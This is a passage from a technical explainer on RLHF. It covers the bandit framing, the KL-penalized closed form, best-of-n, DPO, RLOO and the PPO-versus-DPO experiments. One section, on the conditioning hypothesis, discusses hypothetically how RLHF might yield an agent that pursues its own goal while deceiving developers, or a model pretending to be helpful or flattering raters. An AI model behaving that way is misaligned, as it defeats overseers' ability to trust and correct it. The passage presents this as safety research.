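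| Transitions | Set by the game or physics simulator | The chosen word joins the text | The chosen token joins the text | The chosen token joins the text | The chosen token joins the text |
| Horizon | Every step of a long rollout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Where reward arrives | At every step | Once, for the whole translation | Once, for the whole text | Once, for the whole summary | Once, for the whole answer |
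| Discount rate | 0.99 (games), 0.995 (robots) | None | 1, so no discounting | 1, so no discounting | None in the stated objective |
| KL penalty | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refreshing of the reward model | Throughout training | No reward model | 19 times per run, or never | Between runs, four versions | Between runs, mostly on supervised models' answers |

The name "RL from human feedback" carried over from the system in the first column to the one in the last, although the two differ in nearly every row. Both have a learned reward, but the later system has neither a responsive environment nor a random start. Only the three OpenAI text systems are open to all three charges, since a fixed formula scored the translation system.

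The last two rows are connected. The 2017 system had no starting model worth staying close to, so fresh judgements were its only protection against a policy that moved beyond what its reward predictor could score accurately. A pretrained language model allows a protection that needs less human feedback, a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty was introduced, feedback became less frequent. This simplified training and made the outcome depend much more on the starting model.

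Work on games was already moving away from training agents from a random start. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues extended the 2017 method in 2018 by pretraining the agent on human demonstrations, which they assumed were always better than the agent's own attempts.

### One long action or many short ones

Ouyang and colleagues called their task a bandit. Stiennon and colleagues, whose method Ouyang's team followed, described each token as a time step and the episode as ending when the policy produces an end-of-text token. Both are correct descriptions of the same kind of training.

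In the answer-level description, the prompt x is the context and the complete answer y is a single action, so the task is a contextual bandit with a huge number of possible actions. GPT-2 and the summarization models choose from 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^226 possible strings of 48 tokens, roughly the longest summary that Stiennon and colleagues allowed.

In the token-level description, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic and known in advance, because the chosen token simply joins the end of the text. In the notation of the MDP, p(s′, r | s, a) equals 1 for exactly one next state and reward, and 0 for all others. The reward is zero at every step until the answer is finished, when the reward model's score r arrives. (The KL penalty is left out for the moment.)

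REINFORCE gives the same update under both. Write π for the policy, J for the expected reward, b for the baseline, and ∇ for the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. For the answer-level description, the gradient is

∇J = E[(r − b) ∇ln π(y | x)]

where E means the average over prompts and sampled answers. This is the rule that Williams gave for immediate reward, with a whole answer as the output.

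A language model computes the probability of an answer one token at a time. For an answer with T tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

∇ln π(y | x) = Σ ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)

where the sum runs over all tokens t = 1 to T and s_t is the state before token t, that is, the prompt and the tokens already written.

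For the token-level description, each token gets credit for the return G(t) that follows it:

∇J = E[Σ (G(t) − b) ∇ln π(y_t | s_t)]

If the only reward is the final score r and there is no discounting, then G(t) = r for every token. The factor (r − b) is then the same in every term and can move outside the sum. The remaining sum, Σ ∇ln π(y_t | s_t), equals ∇ln π(y | x), so the two gradients are identical for every sampled answer, not just on average.

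Suppose, for example, that answer B to the moon prompt had only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and scored 0.5 above the average. The answer-level rule pushes up the log-probability of the whole answer, ln 0.1, with a weight of 0.5. The token-level rule pushes up the log-probability of each token, ln 0.5 and ln 0.2, with the same weight. Since ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = ln 0.1, both rules move the parameters by the same amount in the same direction.

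This equality depends on several conditions, one of which is that rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 48-token summary would get about 62% of the credit that the last one gets, and the first token of a 500-token answer would get less than 1%. Discounting would also give a long answer a lower return than a short one with the same positive score. Neither effect reflects the quality of the text, which helps explain why the text systems dropped discounting.

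The KL penalty is a smaller complication. The penalty for a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' penalties, so the total is the same under either description. A token can't affect what was written earlier, so a token-level learner can count against each token only the penalties from that token onward. This reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average.

PPO departs further from the answer-level rule. Its limit and its estimator both work token by token, so unlike plain REINFORCE, it depends on the token-level description. Researchers later tested whether language models need these additions.

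The critics are therefore right that nothing the model writes changes which prompt it faces next, but each token it writes does change the situation in which it chooses the next token. A model that opens its answer to the child with "The Apollo program" has to continue from those words, which make some continuations likely and others awkward. Working out which of several hundred tokens earned the final score is a credit-assignment problem. On paper, the token-level task also meets Sutton and Barto's requirement that a learner be able to affect the state of its environment.

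But the equality of the gradients proves less than it seems to, because a similar calculation works for Pong. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the game's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the game's responses drop out of the gradient because they don't contain the policy's parameters. A Pong player trained by REINFORCE on the final result would therefore get an update of the same form, with the same factor (r − b) on every move.

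The difference is whether the actions can be bundled in advance. A language model's 48 tokens can be described as one action without losing anything, because only the prompt and the model's own sampling determine what happens between the first token and the last. A Pong player who had to commit to every paddle movement before the serve would lose badly, because the right movement depends on where the ball goes. The horizon therefore doesn't depend on how a rollout is described, although the number of actions does.

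Known transitions also make text much easier to work with than games. A developer can stop an answer at any token, copy the text, and try ten different continuations from that point. Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not assume that they could return a game or robot to an arbitrary state, so people often had to compare clips that began in different situations. Text also loses this advantage once a user or a program replies partway through, because the next state then contains something the policy did not write.

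## 2022 to 2023: the argument that preference training only reweights the starting model

A precise version of the reweighting argument appeared in 2022, based on Ziegler and colleagues' remark that the best policy under the KL penalty is a reweighted copy of the starting model.

### The best policy under the KL penalty

Take a single prompt. The starting model gives answer y the probability π₀(y), the tuned policy gives it π(y), the reward is r(y), and β is the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. The RL stage tries to maximize

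J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model, KL(π‖π₀), measured in nats (natural-log units). Finding the maximum takes four steps.

1. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
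2. The numbers π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) are positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Substituting Zπ*(y) into the first step gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).
4. The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. J is therefore largest when π equals π*.

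The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizes. If one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 0.5.

The proof comes from older work on control, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it for whole rollouts. That version needs care when the environment responds randomly. If a game rewards rolling a six, reweighting whole rollouts by reward would make sixes more common, which no policy can do. The problem does not arise when the model writes an answer without interruption, because the policy controls every token.

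Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, with the invented starting probabilities and rewards below.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

For β = 1, the four products are 0.70, 0.68, 0.98 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 2.51, gives the fourth column. Answer 4 becomes 59 times as common but is still the rarest. Halving β makes it the most common, although the starting model gave it once in a thousand attempts. Reweighting can therefore change behaviour by a large amount.

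Without the penalty, the optimal policy in this example would always give answer 4, which earns the full reward of 5. But that policy would incur a penalty of ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, so at β = 1 its total would be −1.9. The starting model, which incurs no penalty, gets 0.4, and the best policy with the penalty gets 0.92.

### Updating a belief instead of seeking reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start with plain reward maximization. Under this objective, the best language model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and argue that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a model that could write only one thing would be undesirable. They allow that a single best output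 may be all a user wants from a translation or a summary, but a spread of outputs also shows how uncertain the model is.

On this view, the KL penalty turns the task into Bayesian inference, which revises a belief in light of evidence. The starting model is the prior (the initial belief), the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior (the revised belief).

The analogy is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the starting model answers the moon prompt with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and a judge would call A suitable for a six-year-old with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. If the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability and β is 1, the reweighted values are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for B, or 69% and 31% after renormalizing. Sampling answers from the starting model and keeping only those the judge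 approved would give the same proportions. Setting β to 0.5 squares the judge's probabilities, as if two independent judges both had to approve, and raises B to 64%.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their main argument, which they call a double dissociation, is that reward maximization without the KL term produces degenerate text, while some methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution, but are not equivalent to RL, work about as well as RLHF. They infer that the divergence explains RLHF's success, and that RL is another description of the method that happens to be correct for one particular choice of reward.

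That choice is odd by the standards of Sutton and Barto's textbook, which places the reward outside the learner's control. If the penalty counts as part of the reward, the reward for an answer depends on how probable the policy currently makes that answer, so it changes as the policy learns.

But the argument concerns the objective, not how the model learns. In RLHF the policy still learns from trials, writing answers and adjusting to the scores they receive. The equivalence between RLHF and Bayesian inference is not specific to language models. Korbak and colleagues derive it from control as inference, a framework that treats decision making in general as inference about which actions an optimal agent would take, and which can reproduce ordinary RL. The Bayesian reading would also apply to a robot trained with a penalty for leaving its initial policy.

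They also acknowledge that their account takes the reward model as given, although a policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and that it offers developers little help in choosing settings. They had not explained why, in experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The closed form partly explains this. If the starting model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best policy's average reward exceeds the starting model's by exactly σ√(2·KL). But this formula describes the best policies at different values of β, and a policy partway through training may not be one of them.

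### Choosing the best of several attempts

Best-of-n sampling reweights a model's outputs without any training. The starting model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Every answer the user receives therefore comes from the unchanged starting model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting probabilities. Let F(y) be the chance that one attempt scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of n attempts is y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, because all the attempts must score no higher than y and at least one must match it. With n = 16, the four answers in the table would have probabilities of about 0.003, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.016. Answer 2 becomes more likely and answer 3 becomes the most likely,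 but answer 4 is still rare because 16 attempts seldom include it. Answer 4 would appear half the time, as it does under the best policy at β = 0.5, with about 693 attempts.

Several earlier papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. In the four-answer example, the actual divergence is about 1.6 nats. The gap can be much larger when there are few possible answers. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same answer is unlikely to come up twice.

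They also showed that the best of n attempts beats a single attempt, by the reward model's scores, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100, so most of the benefit comes at small n. When they set the probability of the best answer at one in 10,000, the divergence levelled off and did not rise again until around 10,000 attempts, when that answer started to appear.

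Best-of-n doesn't produce exactly the same probabilities as the closed form, though Beirami and colleagues found that it achieves nearly as high a win rate for the same divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a variant that does converge on the closed form. It replaces the strict choice of the top answer with a random choice that favours higher scores, and the paper proves that the distance from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the four answers at β = 0.5, the bound guarantees a distance below about 0.22 nats with 1,000 attempts. In principle, then, anyone with the starting model, the reward model and enough computing power to write a thousand answers to every prompt can approximate the ideal result of RLHF. On this view, training does the extra computation once, in advance, instead of repeating it for every prompt.

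### Dropping the reward model and the rollouts

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the closed form to remove the RL stage altogether. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can also be worked out from the best policy. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Z is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But people's comparisons depend only on the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A becomes

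P(B preferred) = σ(β ln[π*(B)/π₀(B)] − β ln[π*(A)/π₀(A)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the function that turns a gap of one into 73%. No separate reward appears on the right-hand side. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore puts the language model being trained in the place of π* and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the comparisons people made. Training needs the policy and the frozen starting model, but no reward model, no estimator and no fresh rollouts.

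Suppose again that the starting model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, and that people prefer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of one. With β = 1, the predicted preference matches theirs when the odds of B against A are 2.7 times their starting value, so B rises from 10% to 23%. The closed form also gives 23% for a reward model that has learned a gap of one.

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so it gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the updates shrink as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this shrinking could make the model degenerate.

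*Direct Preference Optimization* describes its method, DPO, as working "without reinforcement learning". *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025), a theoretical preprint, disputes this by rewriting DPO's update as REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other, multiplied by a weight. The algebra holds, but REINFORCE samples its answers from the current policy, while DPO takes them from a fixed collection, which the starting model usually wrote. A DPO policy never gets feedback on answers it generates during training, so DPO fails the one criterion that all the definitions of RL share.

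The two routes have the same target only if the reward model is good enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers in which the reward model's form is too simple to express the true preferences. RLHF then leaves the policy choosing all three answers equally often, as it did at the start, while DPO finds the best policy. The example favours DPO by giving it exact preference data. DPO also did better than PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' own tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, a result that other researchers later tested.

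DPO is the most practical support for the claim that preference training only reweights the starting model. If developers can reach the target of RLHF by fitting a model to previously collected comparisons, they don't need trial and error to reach it. Rafailov and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of preference training as selecting desired behaviour from a model's wide range of knowledge and abilities. Their example is a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes but write code like the rare good programmers in its training data.

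### What reweighting rules out

Taken literally, the claim that RLHF only reweights the starting model rules out almost nothing. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. Every possible answer, including a correct proof of an unsolved theorem, therefore has some probability from the start, and any later policy is a reweighting of the first. Training a Go program from random parameters to superhuman play is also a reweighting, because the initial program gives every legal move some probability.

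Under the closed form, any policy π that gives every answer some probability is optimal for the reward β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under the penalty gives every option a probability above zero if the starting policy does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. But that probability could be as low as one in 10⁵⁰, in which case no user would ever see the answer.

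The claim that preference training only reweights the starting model is informative only if it specifies how much reweighting is possible, which depends first on the strength of the penalty. Under the closed form, the odds of one answer against another can rise by a factor of at most exp(reward gap/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. Stiennon and colleagues tried a coefficient of 0.05, at which a single point of reward multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. With a multiplier that large, the tuned model could routinely give answers that the starting model would never give in practice.

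A second measure is how far policies move from the starting model. Raising the probability of some kind of answer from p to one half requires a KL divergence of at least ½ ln(1/p) − 0.69 nats when p is small. In their comparison with DPO, Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with target divergences from 3 to 12 nats. A divergence of 3 nats could raise to one half the probability of a kind of answer that the starting model gave about once in 1,600 attempts, and 12 nats could do so for one it gave about once in 100 billion. These are best cases, because much of a real policy's divergence comes from changes in wording and length.

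A third limit usually matters before the second one does. The derivation treats every possible answer as if it had a score, but a policy gradient learns only from answers the policy generates. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of one in 100 billion has about a one-in-100,000 chance of appearing in a million attempts, so training will almost certainly never reward it directly, regardless of the KL budget.

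The formula does not cover two ways that training might get around this limit. Training can proceed in stages, as it did with the backflip, and what the model learns on one prompt can change its answers to another. DPO cannot use the first because its answers are fixed in advance. Experiments are needed to show whether either adds abilities in practice, and researchers ran such experiments with checkable rewards in 2025 and 2026.

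### Whether training reaches the target

The closed form makes a testable prediction. Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so tuning should preserve their relative proportions. If the starting model gives two equally rewarded answers equally often, the tuned model should too.

Tuned models often break this rule by settling on a few answers and neglecting others just as good, which researchers call mode collapse. One reason is the direction of the KL penalty. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and tuning moves one to 99.9% and the other to 0.1%. The penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is only 0.69 nats, because the policy still writes only answers that the starting model often wrote. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π), is 2.8 nats, but the training objective doesn't include it.

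*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences while training language models with penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the first divergence, but the second fell much more slowly, and the trained models still dropped some lines of reasoning that the starting model had used.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for how training can reduce variety when each answer is either valid or invalid. The ideal target keeps every valid answer in its original proportion, but a real network may be unable to represent it. Training then selects among the policies the network can represent, and when β is small, a slight advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs any loss of variety. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure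 toward less variety to the reward-maximizing part of the objective. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

These results are evidence against the Bayesian reading as a description of trained models, but not as a description of the objective. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from approximating it, and note that the network may be unable to represent the target. Mode collapse is also not evidence that RL adds new abilities, because policies that depart from the formula in this way do so by losing variety.

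### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asked what the argument would imply for safety. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of text. A user steers it by conditioning, which means specifying something, most simply with a prompt, and having the model predict what would probably accompany it. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor and behaves as if it had been given a condition such as "the following answer is helpful". The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that pursues reward or some other goal of its own, possibly while deceiving its developers.

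If the hypothesis is true, developers can try to make a model safe by choosing the right condition. Otherwise, changing the condition gives no assurance of safety, because an agent would keep pursuing its goal under the new condition.

Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail. First, a predictor of human text needs some machinery for modelling how people plan, and training on helpfulness might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the predictor as unnecessary. Second, training might favour whatever is simplest to encode in the network. RLHF has to build its condition into the parameters, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside, and a complicated condition could take more space than an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward. They consider the hypothesis more likely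 to hold if the result of training depends heavily on where it starts, since it starts from a predictor.

They see Korbak and colleagues' result as a reason to use a KL penalty, provided that the result holds in practice, and mode collapse as a sign that tuned models may depart from it in other ways too. Even if the result held exactly, many conditions would still fit the same reward. Training for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". A reward for beautiful images might select for beauty, for one rater's taste, or for what a flatterer would make to win the rater's approval. They suggest, among other things, asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. This makes the condition explicit, as with the judge of the moon answers.

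The experimental evidence was thin. Work at OpenAI had found that a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not improve true quality compared with stopping early. Hubinger and colleagues took this to suggest that the method of limiting divergence may not matter much. The same work found that larger models mostly started from a better baseline and did not gain more from the training. The conditioning hypothesis would predict this, but Hubinger and colleagues thought rival hypotheses might well have predicted it too.

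## 2022 to 2024: experiments on how much reinforcement learning the method needs

PPO has parts designed for long rollouts in unpredictable environments, such as the value network, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. If preference fine-tuning is close to a contextual bandit, developers should be able to remove those parts without losing quality. Researchers tested this in 2024, mostly on models of about 7 billion parameters. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are dated, but the comparisons between methods are still informative.

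### The whole answer as one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), most of them at Cohere, argued that PPO is poorly suited to RLHF. They treated the whole answer as a single action. They argued that a learner gains nothing from estimating the value of half-written answers, because the score comes only after the last token and the environment adds no randomness along the way. Plain REINFORCE gives the same update whether the action is a token or an answer, so the practical question is whether PPO's additions help.

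Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that REINFORCE is more stable when it starts from a pretrained model, and they attribute its earlier failures on text to random or weak starting points. RL researchers distrust REINFORCE because its updates are noisy, and a few bad updates can ruin a network that began with random parameters. Given a prompt, a pretrained language model puts most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens. Its attempts therefore vary less, which makes large, destructive updates much less likely.

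They tested this by varying how much PPO relies on its estimates. Let V(t) be the estimate, just before token t, of the score the finished answer will get. The credit for token t is

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

where δ(t) = V(t+1) − V(t) is the change in the estimate after token t. For the last token, the real score r takes the place of V(t+1). The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. (The KL penalty is left out.)

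Suppose answer B to the moon prompt had three tokens, with estimates of 0.6, 1.1 and 1.2 before each of them, and a final score of 1.5. With λ = 0, the first token gets 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, which depends entirely on two estimates. With λ = 1, the changes add up and the first token gets 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The estimate is then only a baseline, so an error in it adds noise but does not push the policy in a wrong direction on average. Low values of λ reduce noise but allow the estimator's errors to bias the updates.

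On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ahmadian and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at 1 and fell with each lower value. They also removed PPO's limit on each update, which had taken effect less than 5% of the time, and the reward rose slightly. In 2017, removing the same limit had ruined PPO's performance on simulated robots.

### Using the other answers as the baseline

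Without an estimator, REINFORCE needs another baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues adopted a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), in which the model writes k answers to the same prompt and each is compared with the average of the rest:

credit for answer i = r(i) − (sum of the other scores)/(k − 1)

Suppose four answers score 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Each answer's credit is its score minus a baseline, which is the average score of the other three. The best answer gets 2.0 − 1.0 = +1.0, the worst gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and the two in the middle get −0.33 and +0.33. Leaving each answer out of its own baseline keeps the average update correct. Training this way needs three models instead of PPO's four.

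Cai writes several later methods in the same form as this one and shows that they differ from it mainly in the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For the four answers above, that gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, which are the leave-one-out credits multiplied by a constant.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, and had GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

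| Method | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE on whole answers, one answer per prompt | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient on tokens, with an estimator at λ = 1 and no limit | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
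| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Switching from tokens to whole answers added only 0.3 to 3 points by itself, roughly as expected given that the two gradients are equal. Generating several answers per prompt helped more. REINFORCE with one answer did better than DPO on summaries but worse on both dialogue tasks, and leave-one-out with two answers was about level with DPO on the Llama model.

They also tested a method that still learns from sampled answers but doesn't use a policy gradient. It trains the model to imitate the answer chosen by best-of-n sampling. With four answers per prompt, this method came within 5 points of leave-one-out on summaries and within 2 points on dialogue. It was more sensitive to noise in the scores, because it discards every answer but one and noise can change which answer ranks first. When the researchers added noise, its reward dropped much further than that of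 leave-one-out.

PPO scored 32% on the Llama model, but its answers there averaged 16 tokens, against 61 for leave-one-out with four answers and 104 for DPO, which suggests that this PPO run had gone wrong. GPT-4 was the only judge, and Lambert notes in the 2026 edition of his textbook that it is known to favour long answers. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check its verdicts against people's or study over-optimization. Their results are good evidence that preference fine-tuning doesn't need PPO's long-horizon machinery, but weaker evidence about how far behind a well-run PPO would be.

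None of this removes RL in the wide sense, since leave-one-out still learns from evaluated trials.

### When PPO beats DPO

Two months later, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) defended PPO. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, was puzzled that DPO led academic rankings while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. On the same Anthropic dialogue data, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 judged their PPO model's answer better 42% of the time and the DPO model's better 30% of the time, with the rest tied.

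They traced PPO's poor reputation to its settings. The clearest demonstration used APPS, a set of programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter code model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 answers cut that to 18.0%, so RL with poor settings was far worse than no RL at all. Three changes, added one after another, reversed the loss:

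1. Rescaling the credits within each batch to a common scale brought the result to 38.1%.
2. Much larger batches raised it to 42.3%.
3. Letting the reference model for the KL penalty slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

The last change matters for the argument that preference training only reweights the starting model, because the penalty no longer measures distance from a fixed model. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). If training reaches that policy and it becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, for a total of exp(2r/β), the same as training once with half the penalty. With enough rounds, the penalty stops limiting how far the policy can move. Xu and colleagues made the change because a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to the supervised model on hard tasks.

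They also found a weakness in DPO. Suppose there are three possible answers, the starting model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third, and people have compared only the first two and prefer the first. DPO's training objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers, so any policy that sometimes gives the first answer and never gives the second minimizes it, including one that gives the third answer 90% of the time. RLHF can't reach that policy, because the KL penalty rules out an answer that the starting model never gives. This is an idealized case, since real networks don't output exact zeros. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare.

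Comparisons that do not match the model's own answers cause trouble in practice too. Xu and colleagues took a model tuned on general instructions and trained it on a separate set of safety comparisons. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 42% to 55%, while PPO reached 99.5%. Tuning the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset before applying DPO raised the share to 72%. Repeated rounds of DPO, in which the model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them, reached 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

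PPO's largest advantage came on code, where Xu and colleagues used test results instead of human preferences. The reward on APPS was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The iterated form of DPO used the same test results as labels. The table shows the share of problems solved within five attempts.

| Model size and problem level | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
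| 7 billion, introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion, introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 34 billion, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" claims in its abstract that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases, but on the smallest code model, supervised fine-tuning narrowly beat it at every difficulty level. PPO's lead grew with model size and was largest, in relative terms, on the hardest problems.

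On CodeContests, a harder set, they gave each model 1,000 attempts per problem and submitted ten programs that had passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the supervised model and 16.4% for AlphaCode, a larger specialized model from DeepMind. Ordinary DPO solved none, and its programs were often meaningless. Since the model started at 15%, its training probably broke down, so the result is weak evidence of how well-run DPO would perform.

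In a related test, Xu and colleagues measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 1,000 attempts. It rose from 12.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 21.4% after PPO. On a narrow reading of the reweighting charge, training only makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, so this share should hardly change. Reweighting could still explain the rise if PPO made common the solutions that the supervised model would have found once in 10,000 attempts. Researchers studied that possibility in detail when training on checkable rewards became widespread.

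### The comparison since 2025

Later work has mostly favored training on fresh answers from the model itself, but the matter is not fully settled. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which aims to improve methods like DPO, acknowledges that several studies found training on fresh answers often better than training on a fixed collection. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites the original 2023 DPO experiments as evidence that PPO does worse.

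There are theoretical arguments on both sides. A policy gradient estimates the direction of improvement from a few sampled answers, so the estimate is noisy. DPO is less noisy because it computes its update exactly from each pair. But a lower DPO training loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a case in which RLHF and ordinary DPO reach equally good policies, while DPO on answers freshly sampled from the current policy reaches a better one. The benefit there comes from the fresh answers, since both forms of DPO use the same objective.

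According to Lambert, work around the release of the open model Tülu 3 in late 2024 indicated that some of the compared answers should come from the model in training. But in 2025 the developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently built comparisons entirely from other models' answers. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The rationale is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

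Overall, Lambert judges that RL methods outperform DPO and its variants, which are "a hair behind". He still advises most practitioners to start with the simpler methods, because they are easy to run and the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm. He expects RL's lead to become more secure as developers reuse the tools they have built for training reasoning models. The small gap is consistent with describing preference fine-tuning as a bandit problem.

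### A thousand examples and no reinforcement learning

The comparisons between PPO and DPO leave open what either method changes in a model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this question without using preferences or RL. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a few good examples should be enough for this tuning.

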